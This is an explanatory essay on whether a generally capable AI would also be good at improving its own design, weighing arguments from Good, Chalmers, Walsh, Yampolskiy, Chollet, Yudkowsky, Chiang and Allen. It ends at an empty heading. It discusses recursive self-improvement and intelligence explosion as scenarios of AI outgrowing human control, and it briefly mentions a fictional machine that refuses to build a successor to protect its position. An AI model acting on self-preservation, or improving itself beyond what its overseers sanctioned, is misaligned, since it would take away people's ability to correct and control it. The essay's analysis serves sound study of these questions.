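# Whether General Capability Implies Skill at Improving One's Own Design

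## The argument from general intelligence to self-improvement

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which a machine designs a more intelligent machine, which designs a better one still, and so on until machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. Many writers call this the singularity. The prediction depends on a link between general capability, or how well a system does across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and AI research skill, the ability to find, test and select changes that produce a better AI system. A machine could in principle write excellent proofs and legal briefs but have no talent for making better machines. People who expect an explosion think that combination is unlikely, though several of their critics think it is quite possible.

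The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its classic form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and inferred the explosion in the very next sentence. Written out in steps, with two that Good left unsaid, the inference runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
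2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans designed the ultraintelligent machine.
5. So it can design a machine better than itself.
6. The same goes for that machine and for each of its successors, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good's step from surpassing people in all intellectual activities to designing better machines is contested. It is true by his definition, because "all" includes design, so a machine counts as ultraintelligent only if it beats every human designer. A machine that outclasses people at mathematics, law and chess but is poor at designing AI would fall outside the definition, so it would not be a counterexample. It remains an open question, which no definition can settle, whether machines that look highly capable by ordinary measures, usually an index that combines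 many benchmarks, will also design AI well.

There is a smaller gap between steps 3 and 5. Good compares the machine with "any man", but no single person designs a modern AI system. A machine could beat the best individual researcher and still fall short of the organisation that built it, which can draw on decades of published work. Many copies working together might make up the difference, but that is a further claim.

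Good was less dogmatic about design than the famous passage suggests. Good thought people would need to understand more about the brain or thought to build the first ultraintelligent machine, and would find the right parameters by successive approximation, "using speculation, theory, and experiment". Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and declined to guess what principles they would use.

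### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the argument as explicit premises, so that a sceptic would have to say which one is false. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++. Chalmers gives each premise a rough timescale (centuries for the first, decades for the others) and assumes that no disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

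The step from AI+ to AI++ restates Good's argument as an induction. The series starts with the human designers, AI₀, followed by AI₁, the first machine more intelligent than they are. If each machine in the series can create one that is more intelligent by at least some fixed amount, then enough repetitions lead to AI++. Each repetition relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

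If human designers score 100 and the best machine they can build scores 110, that machine is 10% more intelligent than they are. By the thesis, its best design is then at least 10% better than theirs, so it can build a machine that scores at least 121. That machine can in turn build one that scores at least 133.1. Chalmers offers a hundred times the human score as an illustrative threshold for superintelligence, and the series reaches it by the 49th machine.

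Now let the gains shrink. Chalmers considers a series in which a 10% increase yields a 5% increase at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The scores go 110, 115.5, 118.4, and however long the series continues they never pass about 121.4. Each machine in it really does design a better machine than itself, so step 5 of Good's argument stays true. There is just no explosion at the end of it. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, gets a similar result by supposing that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows as its square. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then make a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, the successor could manage only 19%, and the total tops out at a doubling. (The growth factors are 2 to the power of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and those exponents add up to 1.)

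The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this point against Chalmers. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that the induction requires a fixed minimum gain at every step, so a series of shrinking gains doesn't expose a logical error. This is right, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the proportionality thesis, and Chalmers agreed that the argument's success may depend largely on it. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries in the symposium had focused on the thesis.

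The reply also makes the same point with a parody of Good's argument. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience remarked that the reasoning about designing machines might apply equally to teaching people, and Chalmers developed this into an argument. He defines a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects one. Chalmers points out that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, and that human brains limit what teaching can do. Because the parody has the same form as Good's argument, any reason to expect a different result for machines has to come from facts about machine design.

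Chalmers supports the thesis mainly by observing that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what gets designed. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The comparison is suggestive but weak. Chalmers picks Turing because of what Turing designed, and the example doesn't separate general intelligence from a specific gift for that kind of work. It also gives little indication of what someone 10% better than Turing would have achieved.

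Chalmers lists three ways for the thesis to fail. There might be an upper limit on intelligence, returns might diminish, or intelligence might correlate poorly with design capacity, so that more intelligent systems need not be better designers. Chalmers also restates the argument without the word intelligence, to meet critics who doubt that there is any single, measurable thing of that name. Let G(x) be system x's score on some capacity, and let G′(x) be the highest score on that capacity among the systems that x is able to create. The capacity amplifies itself if G′(x) is greater than G(x) at the start of the series and if, from there on, a higher G always brings at least as large a ratio in G′:

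G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b), whenever G(a) > G(b).

Chalmers gives programming ability as a candidate for G. If such a capacity exists, it will explode, and other abilities will rise to the extent that they correlate with it. This version is easier to defend, but it means that general capability alone is not enough to start the process. A machine needs the right G, and it could otherwise be fairly narrow.

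Even a constant 10% gain per generation leads to an explosion only if the generations are short. At three years each, 49 generations take 147 years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar calculation for steady growth over time. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence takes almost 350 years, and if intelligence doubles every two years, it still takes 20 years. Chalmers gets a faster result by adding a separate assumption about hardware. If the first generation takes two years and each new machine also thinks twice as fast as the last, infinitely many generations would fit into four years, physical limits aside.

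### What there is to improve

The design of a modern AI model is messier than the blueprint that Good's phrase "design of machines" suggests. Its architecture is the pattern of calculations that turns an input into an output. Its training algorithm adjusts the model over a very large number of small steps so that its outputs score better on the training data, which is also part of the design. Training produces a set of weights, often many billions of numbers that nobody writes by hand. The scaffold is ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. A model in a scaffold is called an agent when it takes many steps by itself, such as writing and running code. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat a modern agent as a model paired with a scaffold, either of which can be updated.

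Because the design has so many parts, "self-improvement" can mean very different things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, criticizes terms such as self-refine, self-reward and self-evolve, with some justice, for hiding differences in ambition. Four meanings matter here.

The most modest is a better answer from longer thinking. A model drafts a solution, criticises it and revises it. Nothing about the model changes, and as Chen and colleagues observe, the benefit disappears with the session. The benefit also tends to run out. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, gave a coding agent four rounds in which to fix each of 55 real software issues, and found that the gain from each extra round shrank toward zero. (The problems still unsolved by then were also fewer and harder, so some of that shrinkage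 says more about the tasks than about the agent.)

An agent can also rewrite its scaffold, meaning its instructions, its tools and the way it divides up a job. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. Improving the workshop lets the same hands do more but doesn't make them more dexterous. Scaffold changes last, and they are easy to try and undo.

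Improving the weights changes the model itself. The model might generate its own practice problems or grade its own attempts, and a training run then uses the results. Chen and colleagues note that the quality of this self-generated signal limits how much the model can improve. Some systems also change the scaffold, and *SIA* (2026) describes one of them.

Finally, a system might find a better way to make models, such as a new architecture, training algorithm or method of choosing data. This would then improve every model that anyone builds with it, including the system's own successors.

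Good's argument requires a better method of making models. Thinking for longer doesn't meet that requirement, because it leaves the design unchanged. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give an arithmetic argument against relying on scaffolds alone. If quality starts at V₀ and can't exceed B, all future gains together can't exceed B − V₀. An agent that starts at 0.6 under a ceiling of 0.9 can gain at most 0.3, however many rounds it takes, so the gains per round must eventually shrink. If a model with fixed weights has a ceiling that no scaffold can raise, an agent that rewrites only its scaffold will level off.

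That "if" is an assumption, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge. They propose an experiment on how much a scaffold can add, in which researchers would hold the model fixed and add scaffold capabilities one at a time, but they did not run it. Retraining by an unchanged method plausibly has a ceiling too, and its height is also unknown. Scaffold and weight changes can still contribute to an explosion, most obviously by making an agent better at looking for new methods, but they can't cause one on their own unless the ceilings are very high.

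The argument applies whether the machine upgrades itself or builds a successor. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and replies that the machine could still "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

### When improvement is recursive

Improvement is recursive when a gain also makes the system better at producing the next gain. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program did not improve recursively. It got better by learning from its games, but its learning algorithm stayed fixed, as Ren and colleagues point out, so playing better did not make it better at improving checkers programs.

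Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give an example of recursive improvement. A coding agent writes a script that lets it test pieces of code in isolation, then keeps the script for later rounds. It can now check fixes that it couldn't check before, so the first improvement helps it find others. This is a modest case, and nobody should expect it to lead to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's shrinking series is also recursive, since each machine in it is a better designer than the last. Recursion is necessary for Good's conclusion but far from sufficient.

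Douglas Lenat's 1980s program EURISKO is harder to classify. It could rewrite the rules of thumb it used to solve problems, including the rules for producing new rules, which made it recursive in principle. But Ren and colleagues, citing an early criticism by Jürgen Schmidhuber, say its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and threw out unproductive rules. The system that improved itself was therefore arguably the program and Lenat together.

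Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in another survey titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, stress that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. A system's score could rise over twenty rounds even if it searched no better in the last round than in the first. A fairer test would give the old and improved versions the same new improvement task and the same budget, and see which finds more improvements. They conclude from the evidence to September 2026 that systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

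### The abilities inside AI research skill

Good treats the design of machines as one activity, but in practice it takes several skills, and a system could be strong in some and weak in others. Understanding means knowing why the present design works and where it falls short. Search means finding good changes among a huge number of possible ones. A system can sometimes do this with little understanding if it has a reliable evaluator, which is a test or score for deciding which changes to keep. Invention means creating methods that could not be reached by adjusting the old ones. Execution means writing the code and running the experiments. Judgement includes both research taste, which is skill at choosing the questions, ideas and experiments worth pursuing, and the ability to tell a real result from a fluke.

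Skill at writing code does not seem to guarantee skill at choosing which problems to work on. Chen and colleagues cite an essay in which the AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, but that choosing problems remained a bottleneck.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh objects to inferring skill at self-improvement from general capability. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he argues that intelligence at a task is different from the ability to improve one's intelligence at it, which he calls the meta-intelligence argument. He also quotes a 2011 article in which Mark Greaves and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen raise a second objection. They argue that a "complexity brake" slows progress in understanding cognition, because each advance requires more specialised and complicated knowledge than the one before.

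## The objection that doing tasks and improving oneself are different abilities

In 2016 Walsh expected machines to pass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that runaway growth will follow. He gives six reasons and counts the meta-intelligence argument among the strongest. He writes that people who predict a singularity confuse intelligence at a task with "the capability to improve your intelligence to do a task".

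Walsh starts from the claim in Chalmers's 2010 paper that if we produce an AI by machine learning, we will probably be able to improve the learning algorithm soon afterwards, extend the learning process, and so get a system more intelligent than any human. Walsh asks why that should be likely, when progress in learning algorithms has been neither fast nor easy.

Walsh's choice of sentence is slightly odd, because Chalmers's "we" are human researchers. The sentence supports Chalmers's premise that human-level AI leads to AI beyond the human level, and it relies on what he calls an extendible method, an easily improved way of making intelligent systems. Walsh's complaint about slow progress is a fair reply to the sentence, though Chalmers did allow decades for this step. The machine doesn't have to design anything until the next premise, where it takes over the research, so the meta-intelligence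 argument has more force against that premise.

Walsh's main example is speech recognition. By 2016 deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had transformed the field, and Walsh attributes this mostly to larger data sets and deeper networks. But getting better at recognising speech had not improved deep learning itself. People improved the algorithms by thinking hard about them. In his later book *2062*, which Scroll.in excerpted, Walsh makes the same point with Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that learned to transcribe Mandarin better than humans but would take just as long to learn it again today.

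He adds that learning algorithms often "top out" on a task, after which no amount of tuning helps. This is true of many fixed methods, but speech recognition researchers got past the limits of their older systems by changing the method. When an algorithm tops out, someone has to find a better one. The dispute is over whether a machine could do that, and the fact that algorithms top out doesn't settle it.

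Finally, Walsh notes that people find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general, and he suspects that "electronic brains" might have the same trouble.

The word "confuses" is unfair to at least some of Walsh's opponents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the intelligence explosion, drew the same distinction years earlier. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007 defined recursive self-improvement as a gain in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in how well it does its tasks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns that a change to one component need not improve a system's general research ability. Both sides accept that the two abilities are different but disagree about how closely one follows the other.

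### Three things Walsh might mean

Walsh could mean that general capability does not logically guarantee AI research skill, that the two are separate skills and need not rise together, or that a gain in one never brings a gain in the other. These claims differ greatly in strength, and his text contains support for each reading.

In the Scroll.in excerpt, Walsh says there is "no logical reason" why a machine smarter than us must be able to build one smarter still, and he complains that proponents treat the singularity as a logical certainty. He is right about the logic, since there is no contradiction in a machine that is good at everything else and bad at designing AI. This is enough to answer anyone who reads Good's argument as a proof. But it gives little reason to expect a machine to have one ability without the other, since it is also logically possible for a marathon runner to be unable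 to run a short distance.

The claim that gains never carry over is false, and Walsh himself gives a counterexample when he says people improved deep learning "by applying our own intelligence". They used the same general abilities that let them learn algebra and programming, not an innate faculty for designing learning algorithms. General ability can therefore turn into skill at improving a learning algorithm, at least in humans. AI systems have since done something similar on a small scale. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that runs on Gemini models, found code that speeds up the training of Gemini models.

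Speech recognition is also a poor test of this claim. A speech recogniser turns sound into text but can't write a program or run an experiment, so it can't improve its own algorithm, however good it becomes at recognising speech. Walsh's hypothetical cases are better tests. He imagines a system that learns to understand texts or prove mathematical identities, and sees no reason why it should also be able to improve the algorithm it learned with. But AI researchers spend a lot of their time reading texts and doing mathematics. A system that could do both, and also write code, would have several of the skills AI research requires, though it might still lack others, such as research taste.

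The remaining claim is that these are separate skills which need not rise together. How closely they do is a matter of degree, and Chalmers distinguishes two degrees in the formal version of his argument. General capability *strictly tracks* AI research skill if research skill always rises at least in proportion, so that a system with twice the capability has at least twice the research skill. It *loosely tracks* research skill if, for any level of research skill, some level of capability is high enough to guarantee it.

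Suppose research skill grows only as the square root of capability, so that a hundredfold gain in capability brings a tenfold gain in research skill. Walsh would then be right that the two don't rise in step, so strict tracking fails. But a capable enough machine would still be a superb AI researcher, as his opponents claim, so loose tracking holds. Strict tracking is close to the proportionality thesis, and Walsh only has to deny that much to interrupt Chalmers's argument. To show that general capability won't make a machine a superb AI researcher at all, he would have to deny loose tracking too, and his examples don't come near to establishing that.

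AI research might need a different talent from other intellectual work, or it might need more of the same talent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) leans towards the second reading. It groups meta-intelligence with diminishing returns and limits on intelligence as reasons why self-improvement may be hard, and mentions the difficulty of developing machine learning algorithms. The distinction matters because more general capability should help, perhaps slowly, if AI research is merely hard, whereas if it takes a different talent, a machine could keep improving at everything else without getting better at AI research. Walsh's remark that algorithms improve slowly fits the view that AI research is merely hard, while his speech recognition example fits the view that it takes a different talent.

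### The reply from the definition of superintelligence

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) answers all six of Walsh's arguments. In response to the meta-intelligence argument, he argues that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans in every domain, including AI research. If intelligence can be improved at all, he says, a superintelligence would improve it, potentially up to whatever limits physics or theory impose.

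This definition answers the objection the same way Good's does, by excluding any machine that beats the best humans at everything except AI research. But Walsh's objection is about exactly that machine, and declining to call it superintelligent doesn't make it any better at AI research. The question is then whether anyone will build a system without that gap. The definition makes superintelligence harder to reach, because a machine must beat the best humans even in its weakest domain. If that domain is AI research, humans will have to close the gap themselves.

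The final step also claims more than the definition supports. A machine could be better at AI research than any human, yet find improvements only slightly faster than humans do and still be far from the limit of what is possible.

Yampolskiy does not seem fully satisfied with the reply either. He calls meta-intelligence "probably the strongest" of the six objections, on the grounds that it is still speculative whether intelligence can be improved. Walsh has a slightly different reason, which is that he is unsure whether a machine that is good at other things could find whatever improvements exist.

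Still, the definition exposes a problem in Walsh's position. Walsh concludes that we may get machines with superhuman intelligence but have to "program much of this painfully ourselves". Programming is intellectual work, so machines that were superhuman at everything would be better at it than we are, and we wouldn't need to do it ourselves. Walsh's conclusion therefore requires machines that are superhuman in general but weak at this kind of programming. That could happen, but we would need a reason specific to AI research to expect it. The speech recognisers don't provide one, because they were weak at almost everything.

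### What people have managed

Walsh turns to humans because we are among the best examples we have of intelligent systems. In his 2016 text, he begins the comparison by saying that we use only a fraction of our brains' capabilities. This sounds like the popular myth that people use a tenth of their brains, and Walsh left the sentence out of a later version. He kept the rest of the comparison, which is that IQ scores have risen only slowly over the last century and that raising your own is about as slow and painful as ever.

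In the Scroll.in excerpt, however, he contrasts Deep Speech 2 with humans, "who get to be better learners as they learn new tasks". If that is true, then in humans, the one general intelligence we know well, skill at tasks comes with some skill at learning. The two statements are compatible, since people might become better learners only a little and only slowly. Psychologists have measured how much and how quickly people improve at learning.

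The rise in IQ scores is known as the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples covering almost four million people in 31 countries. Between 1909 and 2013, scores on full-scale tests rose by an average of 0.28 points a year. The gain was 0.41 points a year for fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and 0.21 for acquired knowledge. At 0.28 points a year, scores rise 28 points in a century, which is almost two standard deviations on the usual scale, so "only slowly" understates the gain.

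However, if more intelligent generations were better at making the next generation more intelligent, the gains in IQ scores should have grown. Pietschnig and Voracek found that they had shrunk in recent decades. Psychologists also disagree about how much of the rise in scores reflects greater intelligence and how much reflects familiarity with abstract puzzles. Walsh himself notes that the usual explanations are better nutrition, healthcare and access to school. Those are mostly changes in people's circumstances, so the Flynn effect is weak evidence about whether intelligence can improve itself.

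Schooling is a better test, because people designed it to improve minds. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants. People who stay in school longer may have been more intelligent to begin with, so the analysis used three kinds of study that deal with this problem in different ways. The gain for each extra year of education was about 1.2 IQ points in studies that adjusted for an earlier test score, about 2.1 in studies of laws that forced some pupils to stay on longer, and about 5.2 in studies that compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school.

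People can therefore raise other people's scores on purpose, by a few points at a time. Multiplying the yearly figure by twelve would be a mistake, since the estimates are for one extra year among people who were getting an education anyway. The gain also doesn't appear to compound. Pupils who gain a few points don't go on to invent schools that add more points than the last ones did, which is what Chalmers's teaching parody would lead one to expect.

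Attempts to train general ability directly have done worse. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, where practice at one task helps with similar tasks, from far transfer, where it helps with very different ones. Sala and Gobet (2019), in *Cognitive Training Does Not Enhance General Cognition*, reviewed meta-analyses of memory exercises, chess, music lessons and video games. Practising memory tasks improves performance on them, but they found minimal effects on general cognitive skills. They attributed most of the disagreement between studies to differences in design quality and to statistical artefacts. This is the best evidence from humans for Walsh's argument, and it matches what he says about learning to learn.

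But an AI that designs its successor would be doing research, not brain exercises, so the relevant human question is whether people with more general ability are better at research. The evidence suggests they are. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) examined 1,586 participants in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, a long-running American project that follows people who scored very highly on tests as children. All were in the top 1% for ability and had taken the mathematics part of the SAT, a university admissions test, by the age of 13. More than 25 years later, those with higher scores were more likely to hold a patent or to have published a scientific paper, even among people whose highest degree was the same.

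The result is striking because differences in score still mattered among people who were all exceptional. It is limited evidence about AI, however. The SAT score measures mathematical reasoning, which is narrower than general capability, and a patent count is a poor measure of quality. Abilities that go together in humans also might not go together in machines, which learn from different material in a different way. Even so, AI research would be unusual if it needed a talent unrelated to other intellectual abilities.

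### Clever people who have not made cleverer people

François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras, drew a broader conclusion from human history in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he points out that no single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself. He thinks that if one brain could do this in one lifetime, one of the billions of people who have lived would have done it by now. Civilisation designs AI, using books, computers, mathematics and the work of countless people. Chollet expects future AIs to contribute to civilisation as we do, and to be no more able than we are to design something greater than themselves on their own.

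"Billions of trials" overstates the evidence, because almost none of those people tried to design an intelligence and almost none had a computer. Someone using the same reasoning in 1900 would have concluded that nobody would ever build an aeroplane. Requiring the brain to work on its own also makes the argument much easier to make. No single brain has designed a modern airliner either, and people conclude from this that airliners take a lot of engineers. Chollet may well be right that AI research is similar, but it doesn't follow that greater intelligence wouldn't help.

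Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. He mainly objects to using the range of human ability as a guide to what minds can do. The cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but it would be wrong to infer that no human could reach the Moon.

He also argues that the human range should be narrow. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes working together, and half the population carried each of them. Someone would have all ten with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. That is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination much, so complex machinery tends to be shared by the whole species. Einstein therefore had roughly the same mental machinery as everyone else, slightly better tuned. An AI could have different machinery,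 so the failure of very clever people to redesign themselves is weak evidence about whether an AI could redesign itself.

Yudkowsky gives a similar answer to Chollet's claim about civilisation. Humans built up their knowledge of Go over many centuries, and even a very talented person who had to rediscover it alone would lose to a competent professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days, and became far stronger than any human player. A single system can therefore sometimes overtake what a civilisation has accumulated, and Yudkowsky asks why designing AI should be an exception.

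AlphaGo Zero is a good answer to Chollet but a rather bad one to Walsh. It became superhuman at Go, but people at DeepMind designed the learning algorithm that made it so, and it contributed nothing to that algorithm. In that respect it is like Deep Speech 2. A game of Go also ends with a definite winner, and a researcher trying out a new training method rarely gets such a clear result so easily.

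Yudkowsky's other example is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online with the help of four chess masters. Together, his opponents had thousands of times as much brain as he did. Yudkowsky takes this to show that human minds combine inefficiently, because speech is a slow way to share thoughts, and that one better mind may therefore do the work of many. It's only one game, but the general point is plausible.

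Chollet also claims in his essay that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. To test this, Yudkowsky imagines researchers who think a thousand times faster but can use only computers, with no new physical experiments. He would expect progress to speed up by a factor of perhaps fifty. If instead computers became a thousand times faster and the researchers stayed the same, he would expect a factor of five at most. He offers these numbers as guesses. But if brains were not a significant bottleneck, the faster researchers would make hardly any difference, which is hard to believe.

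### Chiang's compiler

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related argument in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 article in *The New Yorker*. Plenty of people have an IQ of 130 and some have an IQ of 160, but none of them has been able to raise someone's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than producing a genius. They have not made animals more intelligent either. He therefore asks why we should expect a person with an IQ of 300 to know how to produce one with 350. Like Chollet, Chiang thinks recursive improvement does happen, but "at the level of human civilization as a whole" (quoted in *Until Its Time Comes*).

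*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a blog reply, objects to the size of the step in Chiang's example. Going from 300 to 350 at once sounds absurd, but going from 300 to 301 doesn't, and fifty such steps cover the same distance. This makes the example look less ridiculous but does little to refute it, because the fifty steps only add up to 350 if the last is about as achievable as the first. That assumption is the proportionality thesis applied to small steps.

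A better objection is that Chiang's clever people would have to both know what makes a brain more intelligent and be able to change a living brain accordingly. Even a complete theory of intelligence would not give them the means to rewire someone else's neurons. They may have failed only because they could not alter brains, in which case their failure is not evidence about whether they have the right kind of intelligence to work out what would improve one.

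Chiang's other example avoids this difficulty, because it is about software. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. An optimising compiler looks for instructions that do the same job faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can work on itself, as follows:

1. A programmer writes the code for a new optimising compiler.
2. An old, crude compiler translates it. The new compiler now produces fast programs, but it runs slowly itself, because the old compiler made it.
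3. The new compiler translates its own code. The result does exactly the same job, only faster.
4. The faster version translates the same code again, and nothing changes.

Step 3 is real self-improvement, but it works only once. The compiler is now faster, but it can only perform the same optimisations as before. To get any further, someone has to write a better compiler.

Yudkowsky agrees with this. In his 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* he had already used a self-optimising compiler as an example of a process that doesn't explode, and he compared it to a man who buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. If the man spends the interest, his extra income stays at $500 a year. If he reinvests it at the same 5%, the interest earns further interest, and after 30 years he has about $43,000 in bonds, which pay over $2,100 a year.

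So the compiler example is consistent with both Chiang's view and the view he criticises. It shows that a program can improve itself and then stall. Whether an AI doing research would stall in the same way depends on whether a better AI is also better at thinking of new changes. A better compiler isn't, because it only applies the optimisations its programmer gave it and must preserve the program's behaviour. An AI looking for new training methods isn't restricted in this way, but it may still not find any.

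*Sustained Strong Recursion* also suggests a way to test whether gains feed back strongly, which is to give the people or machines doing the work a sudden boost, hold everything else constant, and see how much faster they improve. Yudkowsky applies the idea in a thought experiment about the chipmaker Intel, whose engineers use computers to design better computers in what looks like a loop. He guesses that if they had to use ten-year-old machines, the next doubling in chip performance might take nineteen months instead of eighteen. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on hardware that old. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could string a lot of old machines together, and said he would accept correction from anyone who worked there. Neither had the data. The test is a good one, and it applies directly to Walsh's objection. Researchers could replace the model that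 an AI research team uses with a more capable one and measure whether the team finds better methods sooner.

### Software that can be copied, edited and rerun

Humans are also poor test subjects for their own improvements. Chalmers observes that the standard method of making human-level intelligence is biological reproduction, which is not "extendible", meaning that it can't easily be improved to produce greater intelligence. Someone with an idea for improving the human brain would have to find a volunteer, make a change that might be permanent, and wait years for the result, with no identical brain to compare it against. If the change worked, they would have to repeat it in each new person.

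Software removes most of these obstacles. Yampolskiy lists several advantages an AI would have, including that it can be copied and that source code, unlike DNA, is quick to modify. A researcher can copy a model, change one thing, run both versions on the same tests, delete the worse one and repeat. Hundreds of copies can run at once, and a change that works can go into every copy the same day. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky contrasts this with education, where each new human has to start learning from scratch because nobody can copy and paste what the previous generation knew.

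Humans have had almost no access to the design of their own minds, so their self-improvement would look slow even if general intelligence were excellent preparation for redesigning minds. The human record is therefore considerably weaker evidence that the two abilities are different. A machine that can easily test changes to its own design also needs less insight, because it can try changes without knowing in advance which will help.

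Copying has its limits, though. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* stresses that people can add computing power to an AI but can't attach a second brain to their own. That is a real advantage, but Yampolskiy denies that it counts as recursive improvement. A system that buys more memory performs better without getting better at improving itself, and to qualify it would have to invent a faster kind of memory. Extra copies are much the same. A thousand copies of a poor researcher can try a thousand times as many ideas, but they may all have the same blind spots, and outnumbering Kasparov was not enough for his opponents to beat him.

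Some parts of an AI's design are also harder to edit than others. Changing a scaffold can take minutes. The weights are easy to copy, but it is rarely obvious which of them to change. Testing a new training method means training a model with it, which can be very expensive at full scale, so even an AI with perfect access to its own code may have to choose its experiments carefully.

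## The complexity brake and the growing difficulty of design

A machine with a talent for AI research would still need improvements to find, and they might get harder to find as it went along. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves gave this worry its best-known form in 2011, in response to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a singularity by about 2045. Kurzweil relies on his Law of Accelerating Returns, the claim that the power of information technology grows exponentially and will continue to do so.

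Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, accept that a singularity might happen one day but expect it to take a very long time. Faster chips only run today's programs faster, so Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045 also requires smarter programs. Allen and Greaves think nobody can write these without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, which researchers have barely begun to acquire. Brain science would have to speed up enormously to meet Kurzweil's date. They expect it to slow down instead, because each advance demands more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, an effect they call the complexity brake.

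Allen and Greaves's main example is the brain. In a passage quoted in Arnold Kling's blog post *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast it with a computer, whose memory consists of billions of identical transistors in regular arrays. They say that evolution and experience have refined every circuit in the brain individually, and that the closer anyone looks, the more variation they find. Kling thinks cancer research and macroeconomics have the same problem. One of his readers objected that the world looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it, and another replied that Newton's work exposed complexity nobody had known about. Both have a point, which is a problem for Allen and Greaves because it means deeper understanding sometimes reduces how much a researcher has to know.

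The article also considers two ways of doing without a full understanding of the brain: copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out both in a step-by-step reconstruction. Allen and Greaves answer that a copy is no use without knowledge of how the parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight. They think the same brake slows AI research, and so also slows building from scratch.

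AI Impacts complains that the article gives too little support for its claims about rates of progress, and this seems fair. Even if understanding is advancing slowly and has a long way to go, it's hard to say whether it will be sufficient by a particular date without measuring both how fast it is advancing and how much remains.

### From neuroscientists to machines

Allen and Greaves were writing about people who study brains. Using the brake to argue against an intelligence explosion requires the further claim that a machine studying its own design would slow down in the same way.

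Some of the causes might not apply to a machine working on its own design. Specialisation slows people down partly because a career is too short to master every field, which would be less of a problem for a machine that had absorbed them all. The architecture of a modern AI model is also a fairly compact program that repeats the same kind of layer many times, so it is more like Allen and Greaves's computer than their brain. However, researchers find the model's weights very hard to interpret.

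In one respect the machine might be worse off. The human brain stays much the same while neuroscientists study it, whereas an AI that improves its design may make that design more complicated and so have more to understand the next time. (There may also be logical limits on how fully any system can understand itself, which is a separate problem.)

### Kurzweil's genome argument

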